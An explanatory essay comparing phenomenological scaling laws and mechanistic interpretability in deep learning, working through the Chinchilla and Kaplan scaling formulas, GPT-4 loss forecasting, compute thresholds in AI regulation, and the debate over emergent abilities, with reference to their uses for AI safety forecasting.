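# Phenomenological and mechanistic science of deep learning, and what each offers AI safety

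## Two ways to explain a neural network

Deep learning is the method behind today's chatbots, image generators and coding agents. Engineers set up a large mathematical function, called a neural network, and a computer adjusts it on examples until its outputs are good enough to use. Nobody writes down the rules that the finished network follows, so researchers have to study it much as they would a natural object. Some look for phenomenological laws, or regularities in what networks do, such as how performance improves as networks grow. Others look for mechanistic explanations of how the parts of a network produce its answers. AI safety researchers are interested in both because they want to foresee dangerous abilities and failures before these cause harm.

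### What a network is and how training works

A network consists of layers of simple arithmetic. Each layer takes in a list of numbers, multiplies them by numbers called parameters (or weights), adds up the products, and passes each sum through a simple function, such as one that turns negative numbers into zero. The parameters are adjusted during training and stay fixed afterward. A neuron is a single unit that produces one of a layer's outputs. The numbers that the layers compute for a given input are the network's activations, which differ from input to input.

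A language model is a network that takes in text as tokens, which are words or pieces of words, and outputs a probability for every token that could come next. Training starts from random parameters. The computer runs the network on some text, calculates a loss that is lower for better predictions, and works out whether a small increase in each parameter would raise or lower that loss. Then it shifts every parameter slightly in the direction that lowers the loss and repeats the process with more text. One step is θ_new = θ_old − η∇L(θ_old), where θ stands for all the parameters, L for the loss, ∇L for the direction in which the loss rises fastest, and η for the size of the step.

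The loss is the number that training reduces. For a language model, it is the average of −ln(p), where p is the probability the network gave to the actual next token. A probability of 0.5 gives a loss of 0.69, a probability of 0.01 gives 4.6, and a probability of 1 gives 0. Compute is the total number of arithmetic operations in training, which is roughly proportional to the number of parameters times the number of training tokens.

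An experimenter can record every parameter, activation and loss value in a neural network. *There Will Be a Scientific Theory of Deep Learning* (Simon, Kunin and colleagues, 2026) points out that few fast-moving sciences have governing equations this easy to see, and attributes the difficulty of explaining networks to their complexity. Billions of numbers interact, and listing them all does little to explain a chatbot's answer, just as listing the positions of air molecules does little to explain a storm.

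### Laws that describe without explaining

One way to handle the complexity is to measure the network as a whole and ignore its parts. Within a family of similar networks, the final loss follows a power law in compute, amount of data and network size. A power law has the form y = k·x^b, so multiplying x by a fixed factor always multiplies y by another fixed factor.

Suppose that a model trained with 1 unit of compute reaches a loss of 4.00, and that every tenfold increase in compute multiplies the loss by 0.8. Then 10 units give 3.20, 100 units give 2.56 and 1,000 units give 2.05. On ordinary axes these points form a curve that drops steeply and then flattens. On logarithmic axes, where each equal step multiplies the value by ten, they lie on a straight line with a slope of about −0.097, which is the exponent b. Extending the line to 10,000 units gives a predicted loss of 1.64. This prediction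 assumes that the line stays straight, but making it doesn't require knowing why the line is straight.

This is a phenomenological law, meaning a relation between measured quantities that was found by observation and not derived from how the system works inside. Johannes Kepler published the classic example in 1619. If T is the time in years a planet takes to orbit the Sun, and a is its average distance from the Sun in multiples of the Earth's, then T² = a³. This too is a power law, with a slope of 1.5 on logarithmic axes. Saturn, the farthest of the six planets Kepler knew, is about 9.5 times as far from the Sun as the Earth is. In 1781 William Herschel discovered Uranus, at about 19.2 times the Earth's distance. Kepler's law correctly gives Uranus a period of 84 years, even though it is twice as far out as any planet he knew.

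Simon and colleagues class scaling laws, the fitted formulas that link loss to size, data or compute, with Kepler's laws and others that physicists found before they could explain them. They report that nobody can yet reliably predict the exponents from the data and the network's design. They also warn that most large-scale statistics of networks follow no simple law, or none that shows until someone plots them against the right quantity. A straight line on logarithmic axes for one quantity is therefore no reason to expect one for others.

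### Explaining by parts

Kepler's third law relates the size of an orbit to its period for a body coasting round the Sun. It has no term for thrust, so a mission controller can't use it to predict the path of a space probe once the probe fires its engine. Newton's laws can account for thrust because they give a body's acceleration as the total force on it divided by its mass. The controller adds the engine's thrust to the Sun's pull, works out the change in velocity over a short interval, and repeats the calculation to trace the path.

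Newton's laws also give the planet's period. On a circular orbit of radius r, the Sun's pull on each unit of the planet's mass is GM/r², where M is the mass of the Sun and G is a constant of nature. This must equal the planet's acceleration, 4π²r/T², where T is the period. Rearranging gives T² = (4π²/GM)·r³, which is Kepler's law with its constant explained. The equation shows what would change the period. Around a star four times as heavy, a planet at the same distance would take half as long to complete an orbit. Newton's laws also slightly correct Kepler's law. The planet pulls on the Sun too, so M should be the sum of both masses, which shortens Jupiter's period by about 0.05 per cent.

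A mechanistic explanation describes the parts that produce a behaviour and how they interact. The philosophy of science paper *Thinking About Mechanisms* (Machamer, Darden and Craver, 2000) defined mechanisms in biology as "entities and activities organized such that they are productive of regular changes" from a starting condition to a final one. One of its examples is how one nerve cell signals to another. The first cell releases molecules, which drift across a gap and bind to receptors, and the binding changes the voltage of the second cell. If a scientist cannot say what happens at one of these stages, the explanation is incomplete. A complete explanation supports claims about what would happen if something were different, such as which protein a cell would make if one letter of its DNA changed.

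Nancy Cartwright's *How the Laws of Physics Lie* (1983) gives a reason not to rank phenomenological laws below fundamental ones. Cartwright argues that phenomenological laws are true of actual cases, whereas fundamental laws explain a great deal but describe highly idealised objects in models. On this view, to explain something is to build a model from which one can derive the phenomenological laws. A scaling law fitted to real training runs may well describe those runs better than any theory of idealised networks does, even if it doesn't explain the pattern.

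In *Explaining AI through mechanistic interpretability*, Kästner and Crook (2024) apply the biologists' idea to AI. They argue that researchers should investigate complex networks as they would organisms, by breaking a behaviour into sub-functions, finding the parts responsible for each, and intervening to check. Their main example is work by Chris Olah and colleagues on InceptionV1, an image classifier. The team generated the image that most strongly activated each neuron in the early layers, sorted the neurons into families, and traced the weights backwards from neurons that seemed to detect curves. Early neurons respond to simple edge-like patterns, later ones combine these into lines, and still later ones combine the lines into curves. The team then used artificial curves of different colours and fills to rule out the possibility that the neurons were detecting particular curved objects.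 Finally, one of the researchers used the explanation to set the weights of a curve detector by hand, and the hand-set detector responded to test images much as the original did.

That last step is the most convincing, since a wrong account of the wiring would be unlikely to produce a working copy. The circuit (a set of connected parts that carry out an identifiable computation) has about 50,000 parameters but can be described in a few sentences. However, it handles one simple visual task in a network that is small by present standards, so the result shows that such explanations are possible but not whether they are practical for a chatbot.

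Kästner and Crook's other case is more relevant to safety. CLIP, a model that matches images with text, would classify an apple as a phone if someone stuck a paper label reading "phone" on it. Ordinary reliability tests did not reveal this. Inside the model, researchers found neurons that respond both to pictures of a thing and to its written name, which made the mistake easy to understand and to predict in new images. But researchers cannot tell from these neurons how often labels will cause errors in ordinary photographs, so they still have to count the errors.

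### A difference of degree

Few theories are purely phenomenological or purely mechanistic. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Models in Science* gives several competing definitions of a phenomenological model. A common one is a model that represents only observable properties and posits no hidden mechanism. A stricter one requires the model to be independent of all theory, which the entry describes as too strong because many models that can't be derived from a theory still use ideas from one.

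Its example is the liquid drop model of the atomic nucleus. The model treats the nucleus as a charged drop of fluid, borrowing surface tension from the theory of fluids and repulsion between charges from the theory of electricity. This gives the form of an equation for the energy that holds the nucleus together, with a term that grows with volume and two that subtract for the surface and the repulsion. Physicists then fit the size of each term to measured nuclei. The formula explains why very heavy nuclei tend to split, since repulsion grows faster than the surface tension that resists it. It misses the extra stability of nuclei with certain numbers of protons or neutrons, because that depends on how the particles are arranged inside the nucleus, which the model leaves out.

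Mechanistic explanations also contain unexplained laws. Newton did not explain how the Sun's pull crosses empty space, and Machamer and colleagues note that biologists use Ohm's law, a relation between voltage and current, to describe activities inside the nerve-cell mechanism. In deep learning, a theory that explained why loss follows a power law but took the exponent from data would be partly mechanistic, like the liquid drop model. Simon and colleagues hope to go further, with a mathematical theory of the training process that they call learning mechanics. For practical purposes, it matters more which of a theory's numbers were fitted to data, and whether they would change in the situation one wants to predict, than whether the theory is called phenomenological or mechanistic.

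### How the question entered AI safety

Within AI safety, proposals to study networks in both ways are often called "science of deep learning". Marius Hobbhahn set out one such programme in *Science of Deep Learning* (2022), claiming no credit for the term or most of the ideas. A researcher picks a puzzling phenomenon, such as the point at which language models become able to add two-digit numbers, and first establishes which networks show it, when it appears in training and how it depends on size. The researcher then studies neurons and circuits, forms a hypothesis that two people could agree on how to test, and tries hard to disprove it. Hobbhahn hoped that one person with automated tools would eventually be able to understand an important component of a network in under 24 hours.

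The proposal is useful mainly because its tests of whether understanding has grown have definite outcomes. One test is whether a researcher can predict from size, data, compute and training settings alone whether a network will learn something. Another is whether a researcher can tell from the circuits that a network has learned addition, before giving it any sums. A third is whether a researcher can find the part of the network that does a task by running only ten prompts. The first test is suited to phenomenological laws, while the other two require examining the network's internals.

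A commenter on Hobbhahn's post called the field one of the least impactful that people interested in alignment could choose. The commenter argued that the problem was neither tractable nor neglected, because academics had studied for years why deep learning succeeds and had not settled the question. An insight into training, the commenter added, would probably also help people build stronger models. Another commenter replied that training works so well that few people try to understand the networks it produces, so easy discoveries remain. Hobbhahn granted that progress might be slow and that some results would need careful handling, but saw no way to learn which concepts networks acquire, and when, without studying the whole training process.

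The objection that the work is intractable has held up better against a general theory than against Hobbhahn's narrower tests. A predicted exponent is one of the first things one would want from a general theory, and Simon and colleagues still list it as an open problem. *Quick Paper Review* (2026), a response to their paper, calls it closer to a manifesto than a neutral assessment, and says that all but three or four groups in the independent AI safety world gave up on a theory of deep learning long ago. Support for the empirical programme has continued. *Science of Deep Learning more tractably addresses the Sharp Left Turn* compares it with agent foundations, the mathematical study of idealised agents. Both respond to the worry that safety methods found by trial and error will stop working on future systems. The essay argues that agent foundations has made little progress because it assumes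 so little about what those systems will be like, whereas the science of deep learning assumes they will be neural networks, so researchers can experiment on existing ones. That is an advantage if the assumption is right and if the principles carry over to much larger networks, which still needs evidence.

### Three safety questions

The value of any of this work depends on the predictions it lets people make. A useful prediction is accurate on cases that nobody used in making it, holds over a wide range of conditions, and comes early enough for someone to act. Ideally, it also identifies what to change. How much each of these matters depends on the question.

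**What will the next model be able to do?** This case resembles that of Uranus, because the next model lies beyond the existing data but follows the same regularities if developers use a similar recipe. A good answer specifies a task and a level of performance before training finishes, and proves right for a model that wasn't used to fit the curve. The range of the forecast matters a lot, since a curve that holds over a doubling of compute may not hold over a hundredfold increase. Warning time also matters a lot, because a forecast that a model will be able to help with a cyberattack has little value if it is published on the day of the model's release.

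**How often will a given model fail in use?** The model already exists, but testers can try far fewer queries than users will send. If a harmful answer occurs once in ten million queries, a test of 1,000 queries has about a 0.01 per cent chance of finding it, while a service that handles a billion queries should expect about a hundred cases. A good estimate would come from affordable tests before deployment and match the rate seen afterwards to within, say, a factor of ten. ARC, the Alignment Research Center, hopes to deduce such estimates from a network's weights instead of generalising from samples. A method that also identified the kinds of query that cause the failure would show developers where to put their safeguards.

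**Will a model behave differently under conditions nobody tested?** The research agenda *Learning Theory*, from the UK's AI Security Institute (AISI), observes that a model can do well on its training loss and still act unsafely in another setting, for example when the inputs shift, when an adversary writes the worst possible prompt or when human oversight fails. More tests of the usual kind do not settle the question, and testing every prompt is impossible because a vocabulary of 50,000 tokens allows about 10^47 prompts of just ten tokens. *You Are What You Eat* (2025) argues that to get beyond such evaluations, we need to understand how patterns in the training data shape a model's internal structure, and how that structure governs its behaviour on new inputs. A good answer specifies the condition and the change in behaviour before anyone has seen either. It also identifies the part of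 the network or training data that is responsible, so that a developer can alter that part and check whether the behaviour goes away under the same condition.

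## Fitting and extrapolating a scaling law for loss

Forecasts of the next model usually start with its loss, because loss changes more smoothly with scale than most other things developers measure. A developer can rarely afford to repeat a very large training run, so it trains a series of small models first. It measures the loss of each on text outside the training data, fits a formula to the results, and uses the formula to choose the size of the large model and predict its loss. If the actual loss is well above the prediction, something has probably gone wrong in the run.

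### The formula

The best-known formula comes from Hoffmann, Borgeaud and colleagues (2022), in *Training Compute-Optimal Large Language Models*. Working at DeepMind, they trained more than 400 language models with between 70 million and 16 billion parameters, on 5 billion to 500 billion tokens, and fitted

L(N, D) = E + A/N^α + B/D^β

where L is the final loss, N the number of parameters and D the number of training tokens. The other five symbols are constants that the fit has to supply.

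E is the loss that even a perfect predictor would have, because many sentences could continue in several ways and it can't give every next token a probability of 1. The term A/N^α is the extra loss from the network's limited size, and B/D^β is the extra loss from training it for a limited time on a limited amount of text. Both shrink towards zero as N and D grow, so on logarithmic axes the total loss levels off at E, and only the part above E follows a straight line.

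To find the constants, a computer starts from many guesses and adjusts each one until the predicted losses are as close as possible to the measured ones. Hoffmann and colleagues used a measure of error that limits the influence of outlying runs. They published E = 1.69, A = 406.4, B = 410.7, α = 0.34 and β = 0.28. With these values, doubling the parameters cuts the size term by 21 per cent, and doubling the tokens cuts the data term by 18 per cent.

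The formula's form comes partly from theory and its constants are fitted to data, as in the liquid drop model of the nucleus. Hoffmann and colleagues derived the three terms by splitting a predictor's error into parts. They expected exponents near 0.5, based on results about simpler networks and training methods, but both fitted exponents were lower.

### Chinchilla against Gopher

DeepMind already had a model called Gopher, with 280 billion parameters and 300 billion training tokens. Training takes roughly 6 operations per parameter per token, so C ≈ 6ND, where C is the compute. A model a quarter of Gopher's size could therefore train on about four times as much text for a similar cost. DeepMind built one with 70 billion parameters and 1.4 trillion tokens, and called it Chinchilla. The formula gives:

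- Gopher: 1.69 + 0.052 + 0.251 = 1.993
- Chinchilla: 1.69 + 0.083 + 0.163 = 1.936

Chinchilla's smaller size raises its predicted loss by 0.031 relative to Gopher's, but its extra training text lowers it by 0.088, so Chinchilla should have the lower loss. Hoffmann and colleagues found that it did on every part of the Pile, a large collection of text for testing language models. Chinchilla also scored 67.6 per cent on MMLU, a multiple-choice exam in 57 subjects, compared with 60.0 per cent for Gopher. It did better in 51 subjects and worse in four.

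This was a demanding test because the team's comparisons of models of different sizes at a fixed compute stopped at 3×10^21 operations, and Gopher's budget was nearly 200 times larger. But the test was less clean in other ways. The team also changed the optimiser (the rule that turns gradients into parameter updates), which improved the loss by itself. They warn that Chinchilla's larger training set may have contained some of the test text, and that they had only two large runs to compare, with none at intermediate scales.

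### Why the earlier law recommended larger models

Developers had built models like Gopher using an earlier scaling law. Kaplan, McCandlish and colleagues at OpenAI had found in *Scaling Laws for Neural Language Models* (2020) that, for compute C, the best model size grows as C^0.73 and the best amount of data as C^0.27. Under this rule, a developer with ten times the compute would make the model more than five times larger but use less than twice as much text. Hoffmann and colleagues found exponents close to 0.5 for both, so model size and data should each grow about 3.2 times. With a thousand times the compute, the model would be about 155 times larger under the first rule and about 32 times larger under the second. Between the two papers, OpenAI trained the 175-billion-parameter GPT-3 on 300 billion tokens, and Microsoft and Nvidia trained a 530-billion-parameter model on 270 billion.

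Most of the disagreement seems to come from how the two teams counted parameters. A language model stores a list of numbers, called an embedding, for each token in its vocabulary. Kaplan and colleagues left embeddings out of N because this gave cleaner curves. *Reconciling Kaplan and Chinchilla Scaling Laws* (Pearce and Song, 2024) estimates that embeddings add about 47,500 times the cube root of the number of other parameters. Embeddings would then make up 1 per cent of all parameters in a model with 10 billion other parameters, half in one with 10 million, and over 80 per cent in one with 1 million.

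Kaplan and colleagues studied models with between 768 and 1.5 billion non-embedding parameters. As a small model grows, embeddings become a smaller share of it, so the count without them rises faster than the total. If the best total size grows with compute C as C^0.5, the best size without embeddings will seem to grow faster. Pearce and Song simulated 20 models over Kaplan's range with the Chinchilla formula, left out the embeddings, and got an exponent of 0.74 or 0.78, depending on whose constants they used. They also trained five very small models and got an exponent of 0.49 when they counted every parameter and 0.74 when they left out embeddings.

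Hoffmann and colleagues had instead attributed the discrepancy to the schedule for reducing the step size during training. Kaplan's team used one schedule length for all their models, so the loss measured partway through a run was higher than it would have been in a run planned to end there. *Agentic Large Language Models* (2026), a survey, still gives a version of this explanation. But when Pearce and Song switched from a single schedule to schedules of several lengths for each model, the exponent rose slightly, from 0.46 to 0.49, whereas this explanation predicts a fall. Their models were too small to rule out a schedule effect at larger scales, but their simulation reproduces nearly all of the discrepancy without such an effect.

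The mistake would have been hard to spot from the fit. Pearce and Song show that a short stretch of the curve relating the best non-embedding size to compute looks like a power law, although the curve isn't one over this range. Kaplan and colleagues saw no deviation from a straight line, but they noticed that their laws would eventually contradict each other, because the loss predicted from compute would fall below what such slowly growing data could allow. They put the crossing point at about 9×10^23 operations, uncertain by a factor of ten either way, and described it as many orders of magnitude away. Gopher's training compute came close to that figure in 2021.

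### What Epoch AI's refit changed

In the Chinchilla paper, Hoffmann and colleagues estimated the best split between parameters and training tokens in three ways. Two gave about 20 tokens per parameter, the ratio they used for Chinchilla, but the constants in the third, the fitted formula, implied about 70.

Besiroglu, Erdil and colleagues at Epoch AI, a research group that studies trends in AI, checked it in *Chinchilla Scaling* (2024). They reconstructed 240 of the training runs from a chart in the original paper's PDF, reading model size and compute from the position of each point and loss from its colour. Their fit gave E = 1.817, A = 482, B = 2,085, α = 0.348 and β = 0.366, with a best ratio of about 20 training tokens per parameter.

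Besiroglu and colleagues found two causes. The Chinchilla paper had rounded β from 0.2849 to 0.28, which changes the data term by 13 per cent at 100 billion tokens. The fitting program had also stopped before it reached the best values, because it averaged the errors instead of adding them up. A lead Chinchilla author confirmed this. The early stop also explained why the paper gave such a narrow range for one exponent, 0.454 to 0.455. Besiroglu and colleagues calculate that so narrow a range would have required about 600,000 training runs.

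| Constants | Model | E | Size term | Data term | Predicted loss |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Published | Chinchilla | 1.690 | 0.083 | 0.163 | 1.94 |
| Published | Gopher | 1.690 | 0.052 | 0.251 | 1.99 |
| Refitted | Chinchilla | 1.817 | 0.081 | 0.075 | 1.97 |
| Refitted | Gopher | 1.817 | 0.050 | 0.132 | 2.00 |

The refitted constants still predict a lower loss for Chinchilla, but by about half the margin. They do change the advice on how to split a fixed compute budget between parameters and tokens. At the best split, 1 per cent more parameters must lower the loss by as much as 1 per cent more tokens, which means that α·A/N^α = β·B/D^β. For Chinchilla, the published constants give 0.028 on the left and 0.046 on the right, which implies that the model should have been smaller and trained on more text. The refitted constants give about 0.028 on both sides, which implies that its split was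 close to the best.

When α and β are equal, this condition reduces to D/N = (B/A)^(1/α), which doesn't depend on compute. *Evaluating the Robustness of Chinchilla Compute-Optimal Scaling* (2025) uses this to explain why a single ratio works across many scales. If both exponents are 0.35 and B is 2.85 times A, the ratio is about 20.

The two fits also show that the data only weakly constrain some of the constants. They differ by only 0.04 on Chinchilla's loss but by 0.12 on E, the lowest loss that scaling could approach. A fit can therefore predict the loss of nearby models well and still estimate this limit poorly.

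### Forecasting GPT-4

The best-known success of the method is in OpenAI's *GPT-4 Technical Report* (2023). OpenAI used a simpler formula, L(C) = aC^b + c, in which compute is the only variable and c is the floor. It fitted this formula to models that used at most one ten-thousandth of GPT-4's compute. Shortly after the main run began, and without using any results from it, OpenAI very accurately predicted GPT-4's final loss on some of the company's own code, which it had kept out of the training data.

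OpenAI also predicted part of GPT-4's score on HumanEval, a set of short Python programming problems. The usual score is the share of problems solved, which is uninformative for small models that solve almost none. OpenAI estimated how often each model solved each problem over many attempts, took the logarithm of that rate, and averaged it over a group of problems. This average followed a power law in compute, and OpenAI extrapolated it from models trained with at most one thousandth of GPT-4's compute. The company registered its predictions before GPT-4's training finished.

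OpenAI had sorted the problems into six groups by difficulty. The prediction for the third-easiest group was very accurate, and the predictions for four of the others were almost as accurate, but GPT-4 did worse than predicted on the easiest group. OpenAI left out the 15 hardest problems because it is difficult or impossible to estimate a success rate for problems that small models hardly ever solve. This is a serious gap for safety, because the most worrying abilities are likely to be ones that small models lack. Outsiders also can't repeat the exercise, because OpenAI did not disclose GPT-4's size, data or compute.

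### How developers use scaling laws now

Fitting a scaling law is now a routine part of building a model. Developers fit new constants for each recipe (the combination of data, network design and training settings), so the 2020 and 2022 constants are mainly of historical interest. The *Arcee Trinity Large Technical Report* (2026) describes two smaller models that served as steps in a "scaling ladder", which the company used to test its data, design and infrastructure before training the largest model. Microsoft AI's *MAI-Thinking-1* (2026) describes a framework for choosing a recipe by how well it scales. Microsoft's model has about 1 trillion parameters but uses only 35 billion on any one token, so a formula with a single parameter count N doesn't fully describe it.

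The clearest recent test of a forecast comes from Marin, an open project that trains language models. Marin built a set of models called Delphi, with compute budgets from 3×10^18 to 10^23 operations. It fitted a law to the smaller models and registered a forecast for the largest, which has 25 billion parameters and trained on 600 billion tokens. According to Marin's *delphi-3e20-6.7Bparams-7Btokens*, the description of one model in the set, the forecast used 300 times less compute than the run itself and came within 0.2 per cent of the final loss. Unlike OpenAI, Marin released the models, the recipe and the data behind its charts.

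Percentage errors in loss can make a forecast look better than it is, because the floor E makes up most of the loss. With the published constants, the predicted losses of Chinchilla and Gopher differ by only about 3 per cent, but their MMLU scores differ by almost 8 points. An error of 3 per cent would therefore not be small, though an error of 0.2 per cent is.

Delphi did well partly because its designers used a rule for adjusting the step size as training gets longer, so that the large run continued the same recipe. The choice of small models matters too. If every model in the series has 20 tokens per parameter, the size term and the data term shrink together, and the fit can't separate their effects on the loss. *Tokens-per-Parameter Coverage Is Critical for Robust LLM Scaling Law Extrapolation* (2026) fitted laws to series with one fixed ratio and tested them on models with other ratios.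 On average, the Chinchilla formula accounted for 78 per cent of the variation in loss among those models, and Kaplan's formula for 50 per cent.

It is also unclear which equation to fit. The Chinchilla formula adds the loss due to a small model to the loss due to limited data, whereas Kaplan's formula lets the two interact. *Skaling* (2026) combines the two formulas. On one large set of training runs, the Chinchilla formula's error was about three times as large far beyond the fitted range as inside it. The combined formula roughly halved the error inside the range but hardly reduced it far outside. When both formulas were fitted to a more limited selection of those runs, the combined one also had a much smaller error far outside the range, about a sixth of the Chinchilla formula's. A formula that fits existing models better therefore doesn't always forecast better, and whether it does depends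 on which runs are available.

The ratio of 20 tokens per parameter is also no longer a general rule. *Agentic Large Language Models* stresses that it minimises only the training loss for a fixed training budget. A company that expects heavy use of a model may prefer to train a smaller one for longer, since each answer costs less to produce. The formula also assumes that developers train the model on each piece of text about once. As new text becomes scarce, they repeat some of the text they have, and a model learns less from repeated text than from new text.

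### What a loss forecast offers safety

A developer can use a loss forecast to estimate, before or early in a run, roughly how well the model will predict text. Loss forecasts also give regulators a reason to pay attention to compute. Simon and colleagues observe that it is hard to regulate a technology nobody can clearly describe. Compute helps regulators avoid this problem because a developer can calculate it in advance from N and D, and scaling laws predict that more compute will lower the loss if the recipe stays the same.

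The European Union's AI Act presumes that a general-purpose model poses systemic risk if its training took more than 10^25 operations. Since August 2025, developers of such models have had additional duties, including assessing and reducing those risks. California's SB 53, in force since January 2026, sets its threshold for frontier models at 10^26 operations and counts later fine-tuning. Hoffmann and colleagues estimated that the best way to use about 10^25 operations would be to train a model of Gopher's size on 5.9 trillion tokens, nearly 20 times as much text as Gopher was trained on.

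These thresholds are a reasonable way to decide which models deserve a closer look, but they measure danger poorly. With Epoch AI's constants and 20 tokens per parameter, the predicted loss falls from 1.91 at 10^25 operations to 1.88 at 10^26. We can't tell from these losses whether the second model could help someone build a weapon. Gopher and Chinchilla used almost the same compute, so nearly any threshold would have treated them alike despite the difference in their abilities.

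Loss is a poor guide to particular abilities partly because it is an average. A model that gives every correct next token a probability of 0.5 has about the same loss as one that is certain of 85 per cent of the tokens and gives the other 15 per cent a probability of 0.01. Hu, Pan and colleagues (2026), in *Neural Neural Scaling Laws*, argue that such differences in how loss is spread across tokens may reflect different abilities, and find that individual tasks can improve, level off or get worse while the average loss falls smoothly. Held, Hall and colleagues (2025), in *Relative Scaling Laws for LLMs*, trained 255 models and found that clean average trends also hid changing gaps between different kinds of text in the test data. Kaplan and colleagues anticipated the problem in 2020, comparing loss to economic growth, which can be smooth without showing which new technologies are behind it.

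A model's loss does not necessarily predict its harmful behaviour either. Hoffmann and colleagues generated 25,000 passages with Chinchilla and scored them for toxic language with an automatic classifier. The average score was 0.087, compared with 0.081 for Gopher, a negligible difference even though Chinchilla had the lower loss.

Better algorithms further weaken the link between compute and ability, because a new training recipe has a new scaling law. *>10x More Efficient Pretraining*, by the AI company Magic, compares the company's recipe with four leading open models and projects that the recipe could match their loss on held-out maths problems with 15 to 127 times less compute. Even at the low end of that range, a result that once took 10^26 operations would take fewer than 10^25, which is below both legal thresholds. Some of the gain may be specific to maths, but a fixed threshold will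 miss increasingly capable models as recipes improve, unless regulators lower it or also use other criteria. The AI Act allows for other criteria by letting the European Commission designate models below its threshold.

L(N, D) also leaves out everything that happens after a model has learned to predict text. Microsoft AI describes a second stage of training that rewards good answers, in which performance kept rising in proportion to the logarithm of compute. This trend is separate from L(N, D) and has its own constants. Users can then use more compute when the model answers, by letting it reason at length or make several attempts. If a model solves a problem in one attempt out of ten, and the attempts are independent, 20 attempts will include at least one solution about 88 per cent of the time. Anyone who can recognise the correct solution then has a much more capable system, even though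 its parameters, training compute and loss haven't changed.

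## Predicting abilities from loss, and why some appear suddenly

A loss forecast is more useful if a developer can convert it into a score on a task, such as the share of exam questions a model will answer correctly. Developers usually fit a second formula, from loss to score, and put the predicted loss into it. This step is much less reliable than predicting the loss. Some scores stay at the level of guessing while the loss falls steadily, then rise over a short range of scale. Researchers disagree about how many of these jumps come from the models and how many from the scoring method.

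### From loss to a score

The second formula is often

y = a·exp(c·x) + b

where y is the score, x is the loss on some held-out text, and a, b and c are constants fitted to existing models. When y is accuracy, a is positive and c is negative. A model with a very high loss then scores about b, and the part of the score above b grows by a fixed factor for each fixed drop in loss. Suppose that b = 0.25, as in a test with four options per question, a = 20 and c = −2. A loss of 3.0 gives a score of 30 per cent, 2.5 gives 38 per cent and 2.0 gives 62 per cent.

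Gadre, Smyrnis and colleagues (2024) proposed this relation in terms of error rates in *Language models scale reliably with over-training and on downstream tasks*. They trained 104 models with 11 million to 6.9 billion parameters. They used one formula to predict loss from compute and the number of tokens per parameter, and another to predict the error rate from the loss. For one of their largest models, they predicted the average error over 17 tasks to within one percentage point, using models that took 20 times less compute. Predicting the loss alone required only models that took 300 times less compute.

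Two choices made these scores easier to predict. Gadre and colleagues averaged over tasks, noting that individual tasks can be hard to predict. They also kept only tasks on which at least one model with 154 million parameters had scored 10 points above chance, which left 17 of the original 46. OpenAI left the hardest problems out of its forecast of GPT-4's coding score for a similar reason. Both forecasts therefore omit tasks that small models can't do.

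### Emergent abilities

*Emergent Abilities of Large Language Models* (Wei, Tay and colleagues, 2022) defines an ability as "emergent" if larger models have it and smaller ones lack it. It collects dozens of examples that no one could have forecast by extending a curve from small models. On arithmetic with two- and three-digit numbers, GPT-3 models scored close to zero until they reached 13 billion parameters, and Google's LaMDA models until 68 billion. On MMLU, models trained with about 10^22 operations or fewer did no better than guessing, while those trained with 3×10^23 to 5×10^23 did far better.

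Performance that stays flat as models grow can mislead experts. The Word in Context benchmark tests whether a model can tell if a word has the same meaning in two sentences. The largest GPT-3 model scored at chance, and its developers suggested that the network's design might be the reason. Google later trained PaLM, which had the same general design and 540 billion parameters, and it scored above chance, so greater scale was enough.

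The size at which an ability appears also depends on the training recipe. A PaLM model with 62 billion parameters scored above chance on 14 tasks where LaMDA and GPT-3 models more than twice as large did not. Wei and colleagues suggest better training data as one possible reason.

They also saw that the scoring might cause some of the jumps. If a long answer earns a mark only when every part is right, steady improvement in the parts may not show up in the score. On six tasks, they found that the loss on the correct answers improved while the scores were still near chance. But they could not use this to predict when the scores would rise, and they had also found jumps in classification tasks, where a model only has to pick a label.

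### How a harsh metric creates a jump

Schaeffer, Miranda and Koyejo (2023), in *Are Emergent Abilities of Large Language Models a Mirage?*, turned the doubt about scoring into a mathematical model. Suppose that the loss per token falls smoothly with the number of parameters N, as (N₀/N)^α. The probability of getting a token right is then p = exp(−loss), which rises smoothly too. If an answer has k tokens and the errors are independent, the probability that the whole answer is right is p^k, while the average number of wrong tokens is k(1 − p). For a ten-token answer:

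| Chance that each token is right | Loss per token | Average number of wrong tokens | Chance that all ten are right |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.50 | 0.69 | 5 | 0.1% |
| 0.80 | 0.22 | 2 | 11% |
| 0.90 | 0.11 | 1 | 35% |
| 0.95 | 0.05 | 0.5 | 60% |

If an answer has ten tokens that must all be correct, and errors are independent, raising per-token accuracy from 0.5 to 0.8 cuts the expected number of errors from five to two but adds only 11 percentage points to the pass rate. Raising it from 0.8 to 0.95 cuts expected errors from two to a half and adds 49 points. Small tests make the jump look even sharper, because a model with a 0.1 per cent chance of success on each question will score zero on a 100-question test about nine times out of ten.

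Schaeffer and colleagues checked the model against four versions of GPT-3, which multiplied two-digit numbers and added four-digit ones. When they counted wrong tokens instead of wrong answers, the jumps became smooth improvements. When they still scored whole answers but used many more questions, even the smallest versions scored above zero. They also found that over 92 per cent of the claimed cases of emergence on BIG-Bench, a collection of more than 200 tasks, appeared under one of two metrics that give credit only for a fully correct answer. Finally, they deliberately created jumps in image classifiers that had been improving smoothly, by giving credit only when a network classified several images in a row correctly.

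Schaeffer and colleagues acknowledge that errors on different tokens aren't independent, so the table is only a rough guide. They also say that language models may still have some emergent abilities. Their argument is about whether people can predict a jump, and leaves open whether the jump matters. Someone who needs the right sum gains nothing from nine correct digits out of ten, so a model's usefulness for arithmetic can rise suddenly even if its accuracy on each digit improves smoothly.

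### Jumps that survive a change of metric

Some abilities still appear suddenly under less strict scoring. In *Understanding Emergent Abilities of Language Models from the Loss Perspective*, Du, Zeng and colleagues (2024) trained more than 30 models on the same mixture of English and Chinese text. Models with the same loss had about the same scores on 12 test sets, whatever their size. On eight of the sets, scores rose from the start. On the other four (MMLU, a similar Chinese exam, and maths word problems in each language), scores stayed at chance until the loss fell to about 2.2, then climbed.

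For the two exams, Du and colleagues also tried two graded metrics, the probability the model gave to the correct option and the Brier score, which adds up the squared differences between the model's probabilities and the right answer (1 for the correct option and 0 for the others). Both showed the same threshold. The Brier score did improve earlier, but until the loss fell below 2.2 it was no better than 0.75, the score a model gets by giving each of four options a probability of 0.25. An early improvement may therefore mean only that a model has become less confident in wrong answers. This weakens Schaeffer and colleagues' argument, based on Brier scores, that LaMDA's jumps were artefacts, but it doesn't affect their results on arithmetic.

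Du and colleagues compare the threshold to grokking, in which a network suddenly does well on new examples long after it has fitted its training examples. Their finding has limited use for forecasting. The figure of 2.2 depends on the training text and on how the model divides text into tokens, so other developers can't apply it to their own models. And no one knows where a task's threshold lies until a model has crossed it.

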